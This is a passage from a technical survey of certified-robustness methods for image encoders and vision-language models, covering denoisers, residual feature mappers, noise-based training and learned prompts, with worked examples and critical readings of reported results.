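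Jeong and Shin also found that the noise levels with the best individual certified accuracy do not always make the best cascade. How well the classifier at each level detects its own likely errors matters more.

### Matching features as well as pixels

All of these denoisers serve classifiers. For encoders whose features go to a language model, there may be no class to preserve, so Xia and colleagues train their denoiser to preserve the feature itself. Its loss adds to the pixel error the term

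1 − cos(encoder(D(x + ε)), encoder(x)),

where cos stands for cosine similarity. The first version of the paper prints the cosine without "1 −". Minimising that formula would drive the features apart, the opposite of the stated aim, so it is probably a misprint.

The feature term, averaged over the noise, equals 2(1 − S), where S is the Gaussian robustness score of the encoder with its denoiser. Reducing this average therefore raises S and, with it, the guaranteed similarity.

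Two denoised images can have the same pixel error but very different feature errors. Suppose one denoiser makes 10,000 background values wrong by 0.02 each, and another makes 100 values around the panda's eyes wrong by 0.2 each. Both have a squared pixel error of 4, but if the background error turns the feature by 2 degrees and the eye error turns it by 30, their feature losses are 0.0006 and 0.134. For a small error e, the encoder's output changes by about Je, where J is the matrix of the encoder's slopes. The pixel loss penalises the length of e, whereas the feature loss penalises the length of Je, so errors that barely change the feature add little to the feature loss.

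The pixel term is still useful because it keeps the denoiser's outputs close to real photographs. Many images, including some unrecognisable ones, have nearly the same feature. A denoiser trained on features alone could therefore learn patterns that produce the right features in one encoder but not in another.

In the first version, the denoiser was the same kind of pretrained ImageNet diffusion model as in earlier work, run for one step. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned it for 12,000 steps on 5,000 medical, cartoon and natural images, adding the pixel and feature terms to its original training loss with a weight of 0.25 each. The images needed no labels, because the clean image and its feature served as targets.

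### A diffusion model against a small network

The latest version replaces the diffusion model with a small U-Net, a network that shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it, with connections between stages of equal size. The table compares LLaVA's accuracy under three attacks in the two versions. All results also include the learned correction after the encoder.

| | First version, diffusion model | First version, U-Net | Latest version, U-Net |
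|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the U-Net (parameters) | – | 43.7 million | about 10 million |
| Stated number of noisy copies | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Captioning | 82–89% | – | 63–71% |
| Classification | 88.4–90.4% | 84.8–87.2% | 84.8–87.2% |

In captioning, the diffusion model's results are about 20 points higher, but the number of noisy copies and the training of the other components also changed, so the gap doesn't isolate the denoiser's effect. The difference in copies is unlikely to explain the gap. In the first version, going from four to eight copies raised classification accuracy by less than a point with either denoiser, and if more copies also help captioning, using the same number with both denoisers would widen the gap.

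The first version's classification results are a better test because both denoisers use four copies. The diffusion model leads by 5.6 points under M-Attack and by less than 2 under the other two attacks. Captions depend on more detail than a choice among ten animals, so a weaker denoiser may harm them more, but Xia and colleagues did not run both denoisers on captioning under the same conditions. The latest version's classification figures are identical to the first version's U-Net figures, although the stated network size differs. They probably come from the same runs, so they provide little evidence about the smaller U-Net.

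The diffusion model is slower. With four copies on the same graphics card, LLaVA takes 0.66 seconds per image with the diffusion model and 0.32 with the U-Net. An operator with a fixed time budget can therefore afford more copies with the U-Net:

| Denoiser and copies | Seconds per image | Accuracy under the FOA attack |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, 1 copy | 0.28 | 86.2% |
| U-Net, 4 copies | 0.32 | 87.2% |
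| Diffusion model, 2 copies | 0.41 | 88.4% |
| U-Net, 8 copies | 0.49 | 87.8% |

With 500 test images, these differences are within the margin of error, so the two denoisers perform about equally well on this task with equal resources.

The denoiser alone accounts for a small part of the repair. In the latest version, adding it to the smoothed encoder raises classification accuracy under attack by 4 to 6 points, from 66–70% to 71–76%.

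### Which denoiser leads

For certified classification, one-step diffusion denoising in front of a strong pretrained classifier is still the method that newer work has to beat. The 2025 comparison at σ = 1 to 2 supports this on certified accuracy, since extra denoising steps add variance that a single step avoids. The best clean accuracy in that comparison came from a variant of *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* that leaves out the method's usual final stage of unguided denoising. The method uses noisy information from the input to guide the diffusion model over many steps, and its certificate comes from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much a change in the input can affect a random output. The comparison used only 250 photographs, so each accuracy has a margin of error of up to six points.

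The ranking changes if a system needs both high clean accuracy and certificates at large radii. A single noise level trades one for the other, but Jeong and Shin's cascade avoids much of this tradeoff with the same kind of denoiser.

Xia and colleagues report the highest certified results for features with a denoiser in the first version of their paper. At σ = 0.5, the diffusion model and the correction after the encoder together raise CLIP-B/16's average certified radius from 0.33 to 0.89. This radius guarantees a feature similarity of 0.5, not a correct answer, so it cannot be compared directly with the 71% certified accuracy that Carlini and colleagues report on ImageNet.

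## Correcting features after the encoder with a residual mapper

A denoiser never restores a photograph perfectly, and the encoder turns the remaining errors in the pixels into errors in the features. A residual mapper corrects the features themselves. It takes the feature of one denoised copy and adds a learned correction:

corrected feature = feature + M(feature, σ).

The network M outputs only the change to the feature, so an output of zero leaves it as it was. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe their mapper in detail in *Feature-Space Adversarial Robustness Certification for Multimodal Large Language Models*, an intermediate version of their paper dated 29 January 2026.

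Unlike averaging, a residual mapper can repair displacement. If noise rotates the features of all photographs by the same angle in the same direction, the mapper can learn to rotate them back.

### How the mapper computes its correction

The image encoder of a vision-language model usually outputs a sequence of feature vectors, one for each patch of the image. The mapper passes this sequence through three blocks, and each block adds its own correction to the result of the one before. A block works as follows:

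1. It normalises the vectors and sends them through parallel branches. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), here a small two-layer network, processes each vector separately. A depthwise convolution combines neighbouring vectors, one entry at a time. The first block also has an attention layer, which lets each vector draw on all the others.
2. It adds up the outputs of the branches, with the convolution at half weight, and rescales the sum to length 1. Only a direction v remains.
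3. It multiplies v by aσᵇ, where a and b are positive numbers that two small networks compute from σ.
4. Another small network computes a scale factor and a shift for each entry from σ. The block applies both, multiplies each entry by a learned damping factor and adds the result to the feature.

The attention connects patches of the same noisy copy and never links different copies, so it doesn't reduce the certified radius.

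The factor σᵇ shrinks the correction as the noise decreases. With b = 2, halving σ cuts this factor to a quarter. The damping factors start at 0.0005, so the mapper also has almost no effect when training begins. If the small networks in step 3 initially output zero, a and b are both about 0.69, and each block's first correction at σ = 0.25 has a length of about 0.0001.

Step 2 discards the length of the sum, so at a given σ a block adds a correction of similar size to every noisy feature, whether the feature is badly distorted or nearly right. The size of the total correction can still vary somewhat, because the damping factors differ between entries and the corrections of the three blocks can partly cancel, but it depends mainly on the noise level and much less on how distorted the individual feature is.

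### Three loss terms

The training loss for the mapper is

loss = 1 − cos(corrected feature, clean feature) + 100 × statistics term + 0.25 × identity term.

The January version prints the cosine without "1 −", probably the same misprint as in the denoiser's loss.

The cosine term pulls each corrected feature toward the direction of the original encoder's clean feature. Like the denoiser's feature loss, it raises the guaranteed similarity. However, it ignores feature length, so tripling every corrected feature would leave the cosine loss unchanged, even though a language model trained on features of the usual size might not be able to use the result.

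The statistics term addresses this problem. For each entry of the feature vector, it penalises the squared differences between the batch mean and standard deviation of the corrected features and those of the clean features. Tripling every feature would triple the standard deviations and raise this loss.

The weight of 100 has a modest effect because it multiplies small numbers. In a vector of length 1 with 1,024 entries, a typical entry is about 0.03. If the standard deviation of every entry were 20% too small, the squared difference would be about 0.00004, which would add 0.004 to the loss after weighting. By comparison, a mean cosine similarity of 0.90 adds 0.1.

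The mapper can match the batch statistics and still produce the wrong features. If a batch contains one panda and one gibbon and the mapper swaps their features, the means and standard deviations stay the same. Only the cosine term compares each photograph's mapped feature with the clean feature of the same photograph.

The identity term is the squared length of M(feature, 0), the correction that the mapper would add at σ = 0. It keeps the mapper from changing features when the noise is off. This protects the model's accuracy without noise but not its smoothed clean accuracy, because the smoothed model runs the mapper at σ = 0.25 or 0.5, where the term does not directly limit the correction. For example, a mapper with zero identity loss could still map every panda feature to a gibbon feature at σ = 0.25.

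LLaVA scored the same "clean accuracy" of 92.4% with and without the added modules. If the noise was off in these tests, this match is expected, because the identity term trains the mapper to produce it.

The printed equations may even make the identity term unnecessary. At σ = 0, the factor σᵇ is zero. The network that computes the shift has no constant terms, so its output is also zero, and the correction vanishes regardless of training. The identity term is needed only if the code differs from the equations, for example by including constant terms.

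### Training without labels

Xia and colleagues train the denoiser first, then keep it fixed and train the mapper on the features of denoised copies. The encoder and the language model stay frozen in both stages.

For each training photograph, the second stage computes the encoder's clean feature once. It then makes eight noisy copies, each with its own noise sample, denoises and encodes them, and adds the mapper's correction to each resulting feature. It computes the losses and updates only the mapper. Training makes eight passes through the data in batches of 16 photographs, with a learning rate that starts at 0.0002 and decays.

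As in the denoiser's training, the photographs need no labels, and the mapper learns to reproduce the encoder's mistakes. A perfect correction would raise smoothed clean accuracy only to the base clean accuracy.

Training the mapper requires less access to the encoder than training the denoiser with a feature loss. The feature loss requires gradients through the encoder, while the mapper comes after the encoder and can learn from stored features. A developer who can get only feature vectors from a commercial service could still train a mapper and pair it with a denoiser trained on pixels alone.

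The January version sets σ = 0.25 for all encoders but also reports CLIP results at σ = 0.5. Training a mapper at one noise level gives it no examples of how its correction should grow with σ, so the results at σ = 0.5 are easier to explain if Xia and colleagues trained another mapper for that level.

### Lost information and biased averages

A mapper can't recover information that the noise destroyed. If noisy photographs of a panda and a gibbon produce the same feature, the mapper adds the same correction to both, so at least one result is wrong. The mapper also has less information than the denoiser, because the encoder may discard details that are still present in the noisy pixels. When information is missing, the mapper can at best move the feature toward what is typical of its training photographs.

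Different noisy copies of a photograph preserve different information, and averaging combines it. A correction that improves each individual feature can interfere with this. Suppose feature vectors have two entries. Across all photographs, both are normally distributed with mean zero, the first with variance 1 and the second with variance 0.1. Noise adds an independent normal error with mean zero and variance 0.25 to each entry, so it causes scatter but no displacement.

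The correction with the lowest expected squared error for a single noisy feature multiplies each entry by

variance of the clean entry / (variance of the clean entry + variance of the noise).

The factors are 1/1.25 = 0.80 for the first entry and 0.1/0.35 = 0.29 for the second. The second entry of a noisy feature is mostly noise, so the correction shrinks it much more than the first.

For a photograph with the clean feature (1, 1), the noisy features average to (1, 1) without the correction, so the average has a cosine similarity of 1 to the clean feature. With the correction, they average to (0.80, 0.29), and the similarity drops to about 0.90. The correction rotates the average 25 degrees away from the clean feature, and averaging more noisy copies does not remove this error.

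This photograph is an extreme case, because its second entry lies more than three standard deviations from zero. For the more typical clean feature (1, 0.3), the similarity is still 0.98. But the correction also harms the average photograph once there are enough copies, as the expected squared errors show:

| Noisy copies averaged | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
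| 3 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

The correction almost halves the error of a single copy, but with four or more copies the plain average is better. Part of the remaining error is a loss of vector length, which does not affect a cosine-similarity head.

Fitting the correction to averages of eight copies would avoid most of the damage. The best factors are then 0.97 and 0.76, and the similarity for the photograph whose clean feature is (1, 1) rises to 0.99. Xia and colleagues draw eight noise samples per photograph in training, but their loss compares each corrected feature with the clean one separately, so the mapper isn't trained on averaged features. Drawing eight samples only gives a better estimate of the average loss.

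Their mapper minimises a cosine loss instead of squared error, so the example shows a risk rather than a known fault in the mapper. But a cosine loss can also favour compromises. If a noisy feature has a 70% chance of coming from a panda at (1, 0) and a 30% chance of coming from a gibbon at (0, 1), the output with the highest expected cosine similarity points toward (0.7, 0.3), which is 23 degrees from the panda.

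The statistics term works against this shrinking. In the two-entry example, scaling the entries by 0.89 and 0.53 would give single noisy features the same spread as clean ones, and the similarity for (1, 1) would be 0.97 instead of 0.90. The repair is incomplete because the head receives the average, and scaling by 0.53 makes its second entry vary only about half as much between photographs as it should.

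Evaluators can check for this bias by averaging many noisy features with and without the mapper and comparing both averages with the clean feature. The mean similarity of individual noisy features to the clean one is not enough, because a mapper can raise it by reducing scatter that averaging would have removed. This also raises the guarantee, even if the mapper turns the average further from the clean feature.

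### What the mapper adds to the denoiser

Xia and colleagues tested smoothed models with neither module, each module alone, and both. The first two rows below come from the latest version of their paper and the other three from the January version, with σ = 0.5 for CLIP. The last row shows that January version's certified bounds, converted into fidelity.

| | Neither | Mapper | Denoiser | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
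| Latest: CLIP, average certified radius | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Latest: LLaVA, accuracy under FOA attack | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 87.2% |
| January: CLIP, average certified radius | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| January: CLIP, accuracy under FOA attack | 66.2% | 74.0% | 72.4% | 89.6% |
| January: CLIP, implied mean cosine similarity on clean photographs | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

In LLaVA, the mapper alone adds 3.8 points and the denoiser alone adds 5.8, but together they add 16.8. The test used 500 photographs, so the mapper's gain alone amounts to 19 photographs, and the denoiser's is only ten more, too small a difference to rank them. The mapper's gain is much clearer when it follows a denoiser, at 11 points or 55 photographs.

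Two small corrections can have a large combined effect on accuracy because the model's answer changes only when the feature crosses a boundary. Suppose noise turns a panda's feature 60 degrees toward the gibbon vector, and the boundary lies at 45 degrees. If each module turns the feature back by 10 degrees, one module alone leaves it at 50 degrees, where the answer is still wrong, but both together bring it to 40 degrees, where the answer is right.

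The training order may also contribute. The mapper is trained on denoised features, so its training does not cover noisy features that bypass the denoiser. If Xia and colleagues removed the denoiser from the finished system without retraining the mapper, the results for the mapper alone understate how well it could perform.

The latest version's radii for CLIP are harder to interpret. Their table is labeled feature-wise, so they should be the radii for a feature similarity of 0.5. But the table's last row matches the paper's prediction-level results, which give the certified radius for the predicted class. The feature-wise results in the same version give an average radius of 0.455 with both modules, rather than the table's 0.82.

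The radius of 0.34 without either module also doesn't fit a feature-wise reading. In the latest version, only 35.6% of photographs pass the feature test for attacks of length 0.125 with unrepaired CLIP at σ = 0.5. For the overall average to reach 0.34, those that pass would need an average radius of at least 0.73, which corresponds to a mean cosine similarity of about 0.97 under noise. All four radii therefore probably refer to predicted classes. They still suggest that both modules help, but they can't be converted into fidelity.

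The January version lists the average similarity bounds, which makes that conversion possible. For attacks of length 0.25, the bound without either module is 0.662, which corresponds to an average score of 0.831 after the attack. That score is 0.958 in standard deviations, and undoing the attack adds r/σ = 0.5. The total of 1.458 gives S = 0.928, or a mean cosine similarity of 0.86 on clean photographs. This calculation treats all photographs as alike, and the true mean would be lower than 0.86 if they differ.

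By this estimate, the two modules together close about 70% of the gap between the unrepaired encoder's similarity and a perfect 1. However, the January version gives inconsistent average radii for the unrepaired CLIP-L/14 at σ = 0.5, with 0.33 in the separate feature-wise results and 0.41 in the ablation. Both list 0.69 for the repaired encoder. The 0.33 and the average bound of −0.132 for attacks of length 0.75 match the first version's values for the smaller CLIP-B/16.

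Xia and colleagues may have carried the older figures over by mistake, which would make 0.41 the better baseline. The module that helps CLIP more on its own also changes, from the mapper in the January version to the denoiser in the latest one.

For each combination of modules, these comparisons report only accuracy under attack, which is a rough lower limit on smoothed clean accuracy. With both modules, LLaVA's smoothed clean accuracy should be at least about 87%, compared with a base clean accuracy of 92.4%. With the mapper alone, the limit is 74%. Unrepaired LLaVA already has a noisy accuracy of 80.4%, so this limit is too low to show whether the mapper improves clean accuracy.

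The latest version also gives two figures for LLaVA with both modules under M-Attack, 89.8% in the text and 84.8% in the table. The main results in the January version also show 84.8%, so 89.8% is probably a typo.

### Simpler corrections in feature space

Learned networks that correct features after the encoder seem to be rare in work on smoothing. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) examines a simpler correction, adding one fixed vector to every text feature. Models such as CLIP place images and texts in separate regions of the same feature space, and the shift narrows the gap between them. In tests with Gaussian noise on the text features, closing the gap made the models' answers much more stable, and widening it made them less stable. Accuracy stayed the same in classification and visual question answering.

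These results suggest a baseline for the mapper, although the tests add noise to the text features and so do not show that a shift would repair image features after noise in the pixels. Evaluators could measure the average displacement of the features over many training photographs and subtract it from every noisy feature. This would undo a displacement that all photographs share, without attention layers or MLPs. A learned mapper is worth its extra complexity only if it does clearly better than this baseline.

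*Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021) adds the noise after the encoder, which avoids the need for a correction there. Noise at any hidden layer gives a guarantee for pixels only if there is a limit on how much the earlier layers magnify changes. Orthogonal layers provide this limit by design because they preserve lengths, but ordinary pretrained encoders do not.

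Xia and colleagues promise to release their code on publication. Until then, anyone who wants to repeat the ablations has to reimplement the mapper from the equations in the paper.

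## Training the encoder, adapters or prompts on noise instead

Denoisers and mappers repair an encoder's inputs or outputs and leave the encoder unchanged. Developers can instead retrain all or part of the model to handle noisy inputs. The smoothed model then needs no extra network, and the usual guarantee applies as long as the trained weights stay fixed during use.

### Training the whole classifier

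The oldest method is Gaussian augmentation, which Cohen and colleagues used to train their classifiers. It adds fresh noise ε to each training photograph x and minimises the average of −log F(x + ε), where F is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. This average is never smaller than −log(average of F), the loss of a smoothed model that averages these probabilities, so training reduces an upper bound on that loss.

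Adversarial training also attacks the smoothed model during training. Salman, Yang and colleagues call their version SmoothAdv in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). For each training photograph, SmoothAdv searches for the perturbation, up to a chosen length, that most increases −log(average of F). It then adds noise to the attacked photograph and trains the network on the noisy copies.

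Whether the search takes the logarithm before or after averaging affects which attack it finds. Suppose one attack leaves three of four noisy copies with a panda probability of 0.9 and lowers the fourth to 0.001. Another lowers all four to 0.4. The first attack gives a higher average of −log F (1.81 against 0.92), but the average panda probability is still 0.68, so the smoothed model answers correctly. The second attack lowers the average probability to 0.4 and can change the answer. Cohen and colleagues had tried attacks of the first kind and found them ineffective.

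The search takes a lot of computation. On CIFAR-10, it used up to ten steps with up to eight noisy copies each, which means up to 80 passes through the network before each photograph contributes to an update. On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues used only one copy and one or two steps. They also tested ordinary adversarial training, which attacks the network without noise, and found that it gave noticeably lower certified accuracy after smoothing.

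SmoothAdv raised the best certified accuracy on ImageNet from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at radius 2. But training for larger radii can reduce accuracy on clean photographs. Two photographs of different classes can't both have a certified radius above half the distance between them, so training for such radii may make the network misclassify one of them.

In *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022) address this conflict by requiring less robustness on difficult photographs. Their method, CAT-RS, usually draws four noisy copies of each training photograph and estimates the photograph's difficulty from the share classified correctly. It then draws a number K from a binomial distribution with four trials and that share as the success probability. The training loss includes only the K copies with the lowest losses,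 or one copy if K is zero.

Suppose the losses are 0.1, 0.3, 1.2 and 3.0, and the network classifies only the first two copies correctly. Gaussian augmentation would use the average of all four, 1.15. If K is 2, CAT-RS adds only the two smallest losses and divides by four, which gives 0.1, so the network no longer has to fit the two hardest copies.

If K is 4, CAT-RS adds a second loss. To compute it, CAT-RS searches near each of the four noise samples for a change that moves the network's prediction furthest from a target, then uses the worst result. K is always 4 when the network classifies all four noisy copies correctly, but only one time in 16 when it classifies two correctly, so easy photographs get most of the adversarial training.

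The table gives smoothed clean accuracy (certified accuracy at radius zero) and then the average certified radius. Misclassified photographs count as zero in that average. All figures come from Jeong and colleagues, who chose the settings that gave the older methods their highest average radius.

| Dataset and noise level | Gaussian augmentation | SmoothAdv | CAT-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 76.6%, 0.424 | 73.4%, 0.544 | 76.3%, 0.562 |
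| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 65.7%, 0.525 | 65.3%, 0.684 | 62.3%, 0.757 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1 | 47.1%, 0.511 | 43.7%, 0.790 | 43.2%, 0.815 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1 | 44%, 0.875 | 40%, 1.040 | 44%, 1.071 |

SmoothAdv loses between 0.4 and 4 points of clean accuracy compared with Gaussian augmentation. CAT-RS avoids nearly all of this loss on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25 and on ImageNet, possibly because it trains less strongly for robustness on photographs whose correct class does not yet have a majority. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 and 1, however, it loses more than three points. MACER, in the same comparison, directly rewards larger certified radii and reaches 79.5% on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, almost three points above Gaussian augmentation, but it falls below Gaussian augmentation at σ = 0.5 and 1.

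More training data can more than offset the accuracy lost to adversarial training. Pretraining on ImageNet raised SmoothAdv's best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25 from 73% to 80%, and additional unlabelled photographs had the same effect. One of Salman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models certifies 68.2% of photographs at radius 0.435 and has a standard accuracy of 86.2%. They say this accuracy holds "with high probability", which suggests that they measured it with the noise on. Certifying that radius at σ = 0.12 requires an almost unanimous vote, so the model probably uses σ = 0.25 or more. At those noise levels, Gaussian augmentation alone reaches a standard accuracy of at most 77%.

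### Aligning the features of noisier and cleaner copies

The methods above teach the network labels and noise tolerance at the same time. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) found this difficult for a vision transformer trained from scratch, so they trained the features first.

Their pretraining makes two copies of a photograph, x + tε and x + t′ε, with the same noise sample ε but slightly different strengths t > t′. The encoder has to give the noisier copy a feature closer to that of its cleaner partner than to those of other photographs. For a noisier copy with feature a, the loss is

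−log [exp(cos(a, b)/0.2) / Σⱼ exp(cos(a, bⱼ)/0.2)],

where b is the feature of its cleaner partner and the sum covers the cleaner copies of every photograph in the batch, including its own. With one panda and one gibbon in the batch, and similarities of 0.8 to the panda's cleaner copy and 0.5 to the gibbon's, the loss is 0.20. An encoder that gave every photograph the same feature would have a loss of 0.69. Unlike a loss that rewards only stability, this one penalises a constant encoder.

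Each training update treats the cleaner feature as a fixed target and moves only the noisier one toward it. Repeating this at all noise strengths links heavily noised copies to the clean photograph through many small steps, but small errors could add up. If each of 20 steps rotated the feature by 2 degrees in the same direction, neighbouring copies would have a cosine similarity above 0.999, but the noisiest copy would be 40 degrees from the clean feature.

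A second pretraining loss compares two altered versions of each clean photograph, which helps the encoder distinguish photographs from one another. Developers then fine-tune the encoder and a linear head with labels, separately for σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Fine-tuning also rewards confident predictions that agree across noisy copies.

The finished model classifies a noisy copy in one pass, without first producing a denoised image. Lei and colleagues used 500 ImageNet photographs to compare it with diffusion denoisers followed by a classifier the same size as their basic model. The last three columns give certified accuracy at the best noise level for each radius.

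| Method | Noisy copies | Seconds per photograph | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step diffusion denoiser | 10,000 | 232 | 76.2% | 61.0% | 28.0% |
| DensePure, five votes | 10,000 | 3,140 | 77.8% | 64.6% | 23.0% |
| Aligned features, basic model | 10,000 | 6 | 76.6% | 62.6% | 33.8% |
| Aligned features, deeper model | 100,000 | 101 | 77.4% | 64.0% | 40.0% |
| SmoothAdv, ResNet-50 | 100,000 | 80 | 67.0% | 56.0% | 37.0% |

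The basic model is about 39 times as fast as the one-step denoiser. Its advantage in clean accuracy is only two photographs out of 500, but a clearer advantage appears at larger radii. The denoiser's classifier has a base clean accuracy of 81.35% on the full validation set, so smoothing with the denoiser lowers that accuracy by about five points.

Carlini and colleagues did better with a diffusion denoiser and a stronger classifier, certifying 71% at radius 0.5 compared with 64% for the deeper aligned model. Lei and colleagues expect larger models and more training to improve their results, but an operator who uses a denoiser can get a similar benefit without training by switching to a better pretrained classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), which appeared eleven months later, still builds its classifiers from diffusion denoisers.

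On CIFAR-10, the aligned model's clean accuracy is 83.6%, compared with 79.8% for the one-step denoiser and 83.0% for Gaussian augmentation. The 83.0% classifier uses σ = 0.12, while the aligned model uses at least 0.25. At σ = 0.25, Gaussian augmentation reaches about 77%, although with a different kind of network.

### Learning a few prompt vectors

Retraining a whole encoder is impractical for many hospitals, which have few labelled images and use medical vision-language models that others trained. These models classify an image by comparing its feature with reference vectors, which are the features of short texts such as "An H&E image patch of Tumor" (H&E is a common tissue stain).

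*PromptSmooth* (Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) replaces the words before the class name in the prompt with five learned vectors. It adds noise to 16 labelled images per class and adjusts only these vectors until the model classifies the noisy images better. If each vector has 512 entries, as in small versions of CLIP, the method trains 2,560 parameters, or 23,040 if each of nine classes has its own set. Xia and colleagues' small U-Net has about 10 million parameters.

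The learned vectors move the reference vectors and leave the image features unchanged. Suppose noise rotates every image feature by 37 degrees. New prompts can rotate all the reference vectors by the same angle, which restores the correct classification. The image features stay rotated, so the new prompts don't help a language model that takes those features as input.

The table shows clean accuracy with noise added for 500 tissue images from the nine-class KatherColon dataset. The model is PLIP, a version of CLIP for pathology. For each certified radius, Hussein and colleagues chose the noise level that gave the best certified accuracy, so the noise generally increases from left to right.

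| Method | Chosen for radius 0.1 | Chosen for radius 0.5 | Chosen for radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompts | 56.6% | 28.9% | 11.0% |
| Prompts learned on clean images | 71.6% | 22.0% | 11.0% |
| Denoiser trained for the task | 55.0% | 45.2% | 26.2% |
| Diffusion denoiser | 58.0% | 53.0% | 53.0% |
| Prompts learned on noisy images | 81.2% | 75.6% | 50.4% |

In the first column, prompts learned on noisy images gain almost 25 points over handwritten ones. Prompts learned on clean images already gain 15, so most of the improvement comes from learning the task and only about ten points come from training on noise. In the second column, prompts learned on clean images don't help, so the whole gain comes from training on noise.

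A reviewer questioned whether the comparison with the denoisers was fair. Hussein and colleagues replied that all methods used the same medical model. But the denoisers probably ran with handwritten prompts, since their accuracy in the first column is close to the unmodified model's. A denoiser combined with learned prompts would be a better comparison. In the last column, the diffusion denoiser, even without labelled examples, is slightly more accurate than the learned prompts.

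Prompts can't separate classes whose noisy features overlap. On chest X-rays from the three-class RSNA Pneumonia dataset, the learned prompts reach 41.4% at the radius-0.1 setting and 34.0% at radius 0.5, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

Another variant, Zero-Shot PromptSmooth, adjusts the prompts to each test image. It makes 100 noisy copies, averages the predicted class probabilities and takes one training step that makes this average more confident. Combining this step with the prompts learned from labelled images raises certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 52.2% to 74.8%, but clean accuracy only from 75.6% to 76.6%.

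The standard theorem does not support the higher certified figure, because an attack on the image would also change the prompts. The prompts learned in advance from labelled images do not have this problem.

### Adapting the image side

Text prompts alone work poorly at high noise levels, so *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Shamshad, Hussein and Nandakumar, 2025) also adapts the image side. One version of the method, PromptSmooth++, learns text and visual prompts together from a few labelled images. Visual prompts are learned vectors fed to the image encoder alongside the image, so they can change the features it produces.

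The other version uses low-rank adapters (LoRA), which add the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix. For a 768 by 768 matrix, a rank-4 adapter trains 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824, or about 1%. Shamshad and colleagues report high clean accuracy and significantly higher certified accuracy than earlier methods. But they train the adapters on noisy copies of each test image, so the usual certificate fails here too. Adapters trained in advance and then frozen would avoid this problem.

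### Choosing what to train

A language model that takes image features as input has been trained on the features of one particular encoder. If retraining rotated all the features by 90 degrees, a classifier could keep its accuracy by rotating its reference vectors to match, but the language model could not interpret the new features. Training on class labels allows such a change. Training an adapter to reproduce the original encoder's clean features would prevent it, and could use the same cosine loss as a mapper.

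Xia and colleagues designed their denoiser and mapper as add-on modules so that the language model needs no retraining. For a classifier that must answer quickly, retraining is more attractive, because it happens once and avoids running an extra network on every noisy copy. With few labelled images and a frozen model, learned prompts are the quickest option to try. In Hussein and colleagues' test, the prompts took 40 seconds to train and 1.9 seconds to certify an image. A custom denoiser took almost nine hours to train, and a diffusion denoiser needed nearly five minutes per image.

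| Method | Access to the model | Training data | Training cost | Extra cost per noisy copy | Use with a language model aligned to the old features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation, SmoothAdv or CAT-RS | All weights | Large labelled set | High, highest with attacks | None | Needs realignment |
| Aligned features | New encoder | Large image set, then labels | High | None | Needs realignment |
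| Learned text prompts | Gradients through the text encoder | 16 labelled images per class | Very low | None | Compatible, but features stay unrepaired |
| Visual prompts or adapters, fixed before use | Gradients through the image encoder | Few labelled images | Low | Little or none | Needs testing, since features change |
| Denoiser | None with a pixel loss, encoder gradients with a feature loss | None if pretrained, otherwise unlabelled images | None to moderate | Low for a small U-Net, high for a diffusion model | Compatible |
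| Residual mapper | Feature vectors | Unlabelled images | Low to moderate | Low | Compatible, trained toward the old features |
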